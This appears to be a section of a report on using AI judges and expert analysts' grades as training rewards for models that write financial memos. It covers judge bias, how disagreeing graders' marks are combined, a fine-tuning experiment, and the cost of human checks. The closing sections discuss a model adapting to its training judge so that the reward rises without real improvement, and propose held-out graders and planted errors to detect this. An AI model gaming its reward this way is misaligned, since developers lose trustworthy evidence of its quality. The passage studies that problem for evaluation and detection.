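Taking several votes from a judge reduces random error but not the judge's consistent tendencies. In a small test by Lu and colleagues, the chance that a mark differed from the judge's usual one was 3.1% with one vote, 2.2% with five and 1.6% with ten. More votes probably won't make Claude Opus 4.8 as strict as GPT-5.6-sol, which scored the same work 5 points lower on average. A constant 5-point difference would not affect training if the same judge graded all the answers to a prompt. But the difference ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro's work to 6.1 for Claude Fable 5's, so the two judges also seem to reward different features, which could affect what a model learns.

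An analyst's thesis and style affect what the model learns in different ways. A grader who expects demand for cardboard to fall will mark down memos that recommend Alder, but may be too optimistic about another company. Over hundreds of companies, such opinions can largely cancel out, although the model may still learn the grader's view of Alder. A value investor wants to see what the assets would sell for at every company, so the model learns this preference as a general habit.

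When analysts from two schools of investing grade a model's memos, what the model learns depends on how the developer combines their marks. Suppose four of six analysts pass only memos that value the assets, and the other two pass only memos that use the space to describe the market. With majority labels, valuing the assets earns 1 and describing the market earns 0, so the minority has no influence. With the average of the six marks, the rewards are 4/6 and 2/6, so the incentive to value the assets is a third as strong. If each school had three analysts, that incentive would disappear. A memo with room for both topics could satisfy everyone, as the Cedar memo did, but no memo can recommend both buying and not buying.

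Graders who all make the same mistake will reward a model for repeating it, just as they would reward a style they all prefer. If every analyst counts the sale of Alder's warehouse as ordinary profit, the model gets a higher score by doing the same.

Bridgewater's team first bought labels from people who were not experts, and models trained on them did poorly because the labels were often wrong. The team then sent its investors only the documents whose labels a trained model failed to reproduce. This should catch scattered mistakes, which are hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. It would miss a mistake that the labellers made consistently, since the model would learn to reproduce it. Thinking Machines does not report how much the cleaning improved the model.

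### A fine-tuning test with financial models

Lu and colleagues also tested whether training could improve an agent's financial judgment. They had Claude Opus 4.8 build two financial models for each of 150 companies, kept the 146 best attempts, and trained another AI model to imitate them. This was not reinforcement learning, because they never adjusted the AI model in response to scores for its own work. They then compared its performance on 15 tasks before and after training.

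| Part of the score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | +8.4 | +1.8 to +14.9 |
| Mechanical construction | +0.6 | includes zero |
| Assumptions | −4.9 | −8.9 to −0.6 |
| Overall | −0.8 | −3.6 to +2.0 |

A developer who looked only at valuation would have concluded that the training clearly worked. But the gains were concentrated on the items that GAUGE scores against ranges and reference values. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model learned from the data what range professionals' numbers fall in, but not the judgment behind them. This is consistent with the earlier finding that tables of industry assumptions raised the same kind of score.

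The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and it is too small to settle the question. They chose the 146 attempts using only checks that a program can run, such as whether the balance sheet balanced. Because nobody selected the attempts for good judgment, the result does not show that judgment is impossible to teach. A more direct test would have senior analysts choose the examples.

### When a rising reward stops showing improvement

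Averaging scores over many memos can reveal an improvement much smaller than the typical gap between two experts, but confirming it with people is expensive. Suppose a new version of a model writes memos that are 1 point better, and an expert's random error is 10 points per memo. In a blind comparison of the two versions, the expert would prefer the new one about 53% of the time. The developer would need about 1,260 independent comparisons for that preference rate to be two standard errors from an even split. At an hour per comparison, this would take one expert about 32 weeks of full-time work. Few developers will pay for that, so in practice the judge's scores are their only evidence that the model has improved.

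Collecting more comparisons can't resolve a steady disagreement. Suppose the average reward rises from 72 to 75 while value investors grade the new memos 7 points higher and growth investors grade them 1 point lower. The average over the two groups also rises by 3, so the judge seems accurate, but the model is now better for a value fund and slightly worse for a growth fund. The reward would be the same if both groups had graded the memos 3 points higher.

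The developer can check for this by keeping some analysts and a second judge out of the training. If the reward rises but the grades from these analysts and the second judge stay flat, the model has probably adapted to the judge it was trained on. The outside analysts should represent every style the model is meant to serve, and the developer should report each style's grades separately. Memos with planted errors would help too, because a model that has learned to please its graders might still repeat a revenue figure that contradicts the accounts.

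None of the financial studies described here trained a model on rubric marks from experts who disagreed, and *FinAutoRubric* states that it did not study the use of its rubrics as rewards. Researchers could test the effect directly by training one copy of a model on value investors' marks and another on growth investors' marks, then having both groups grade both copies without knowing which was which. If each group preferred the copy trained on its own marks, the reward would have taught each copy that group's style. If both groups preferred the same copy, it would be more likely that one group had marked more accurately.
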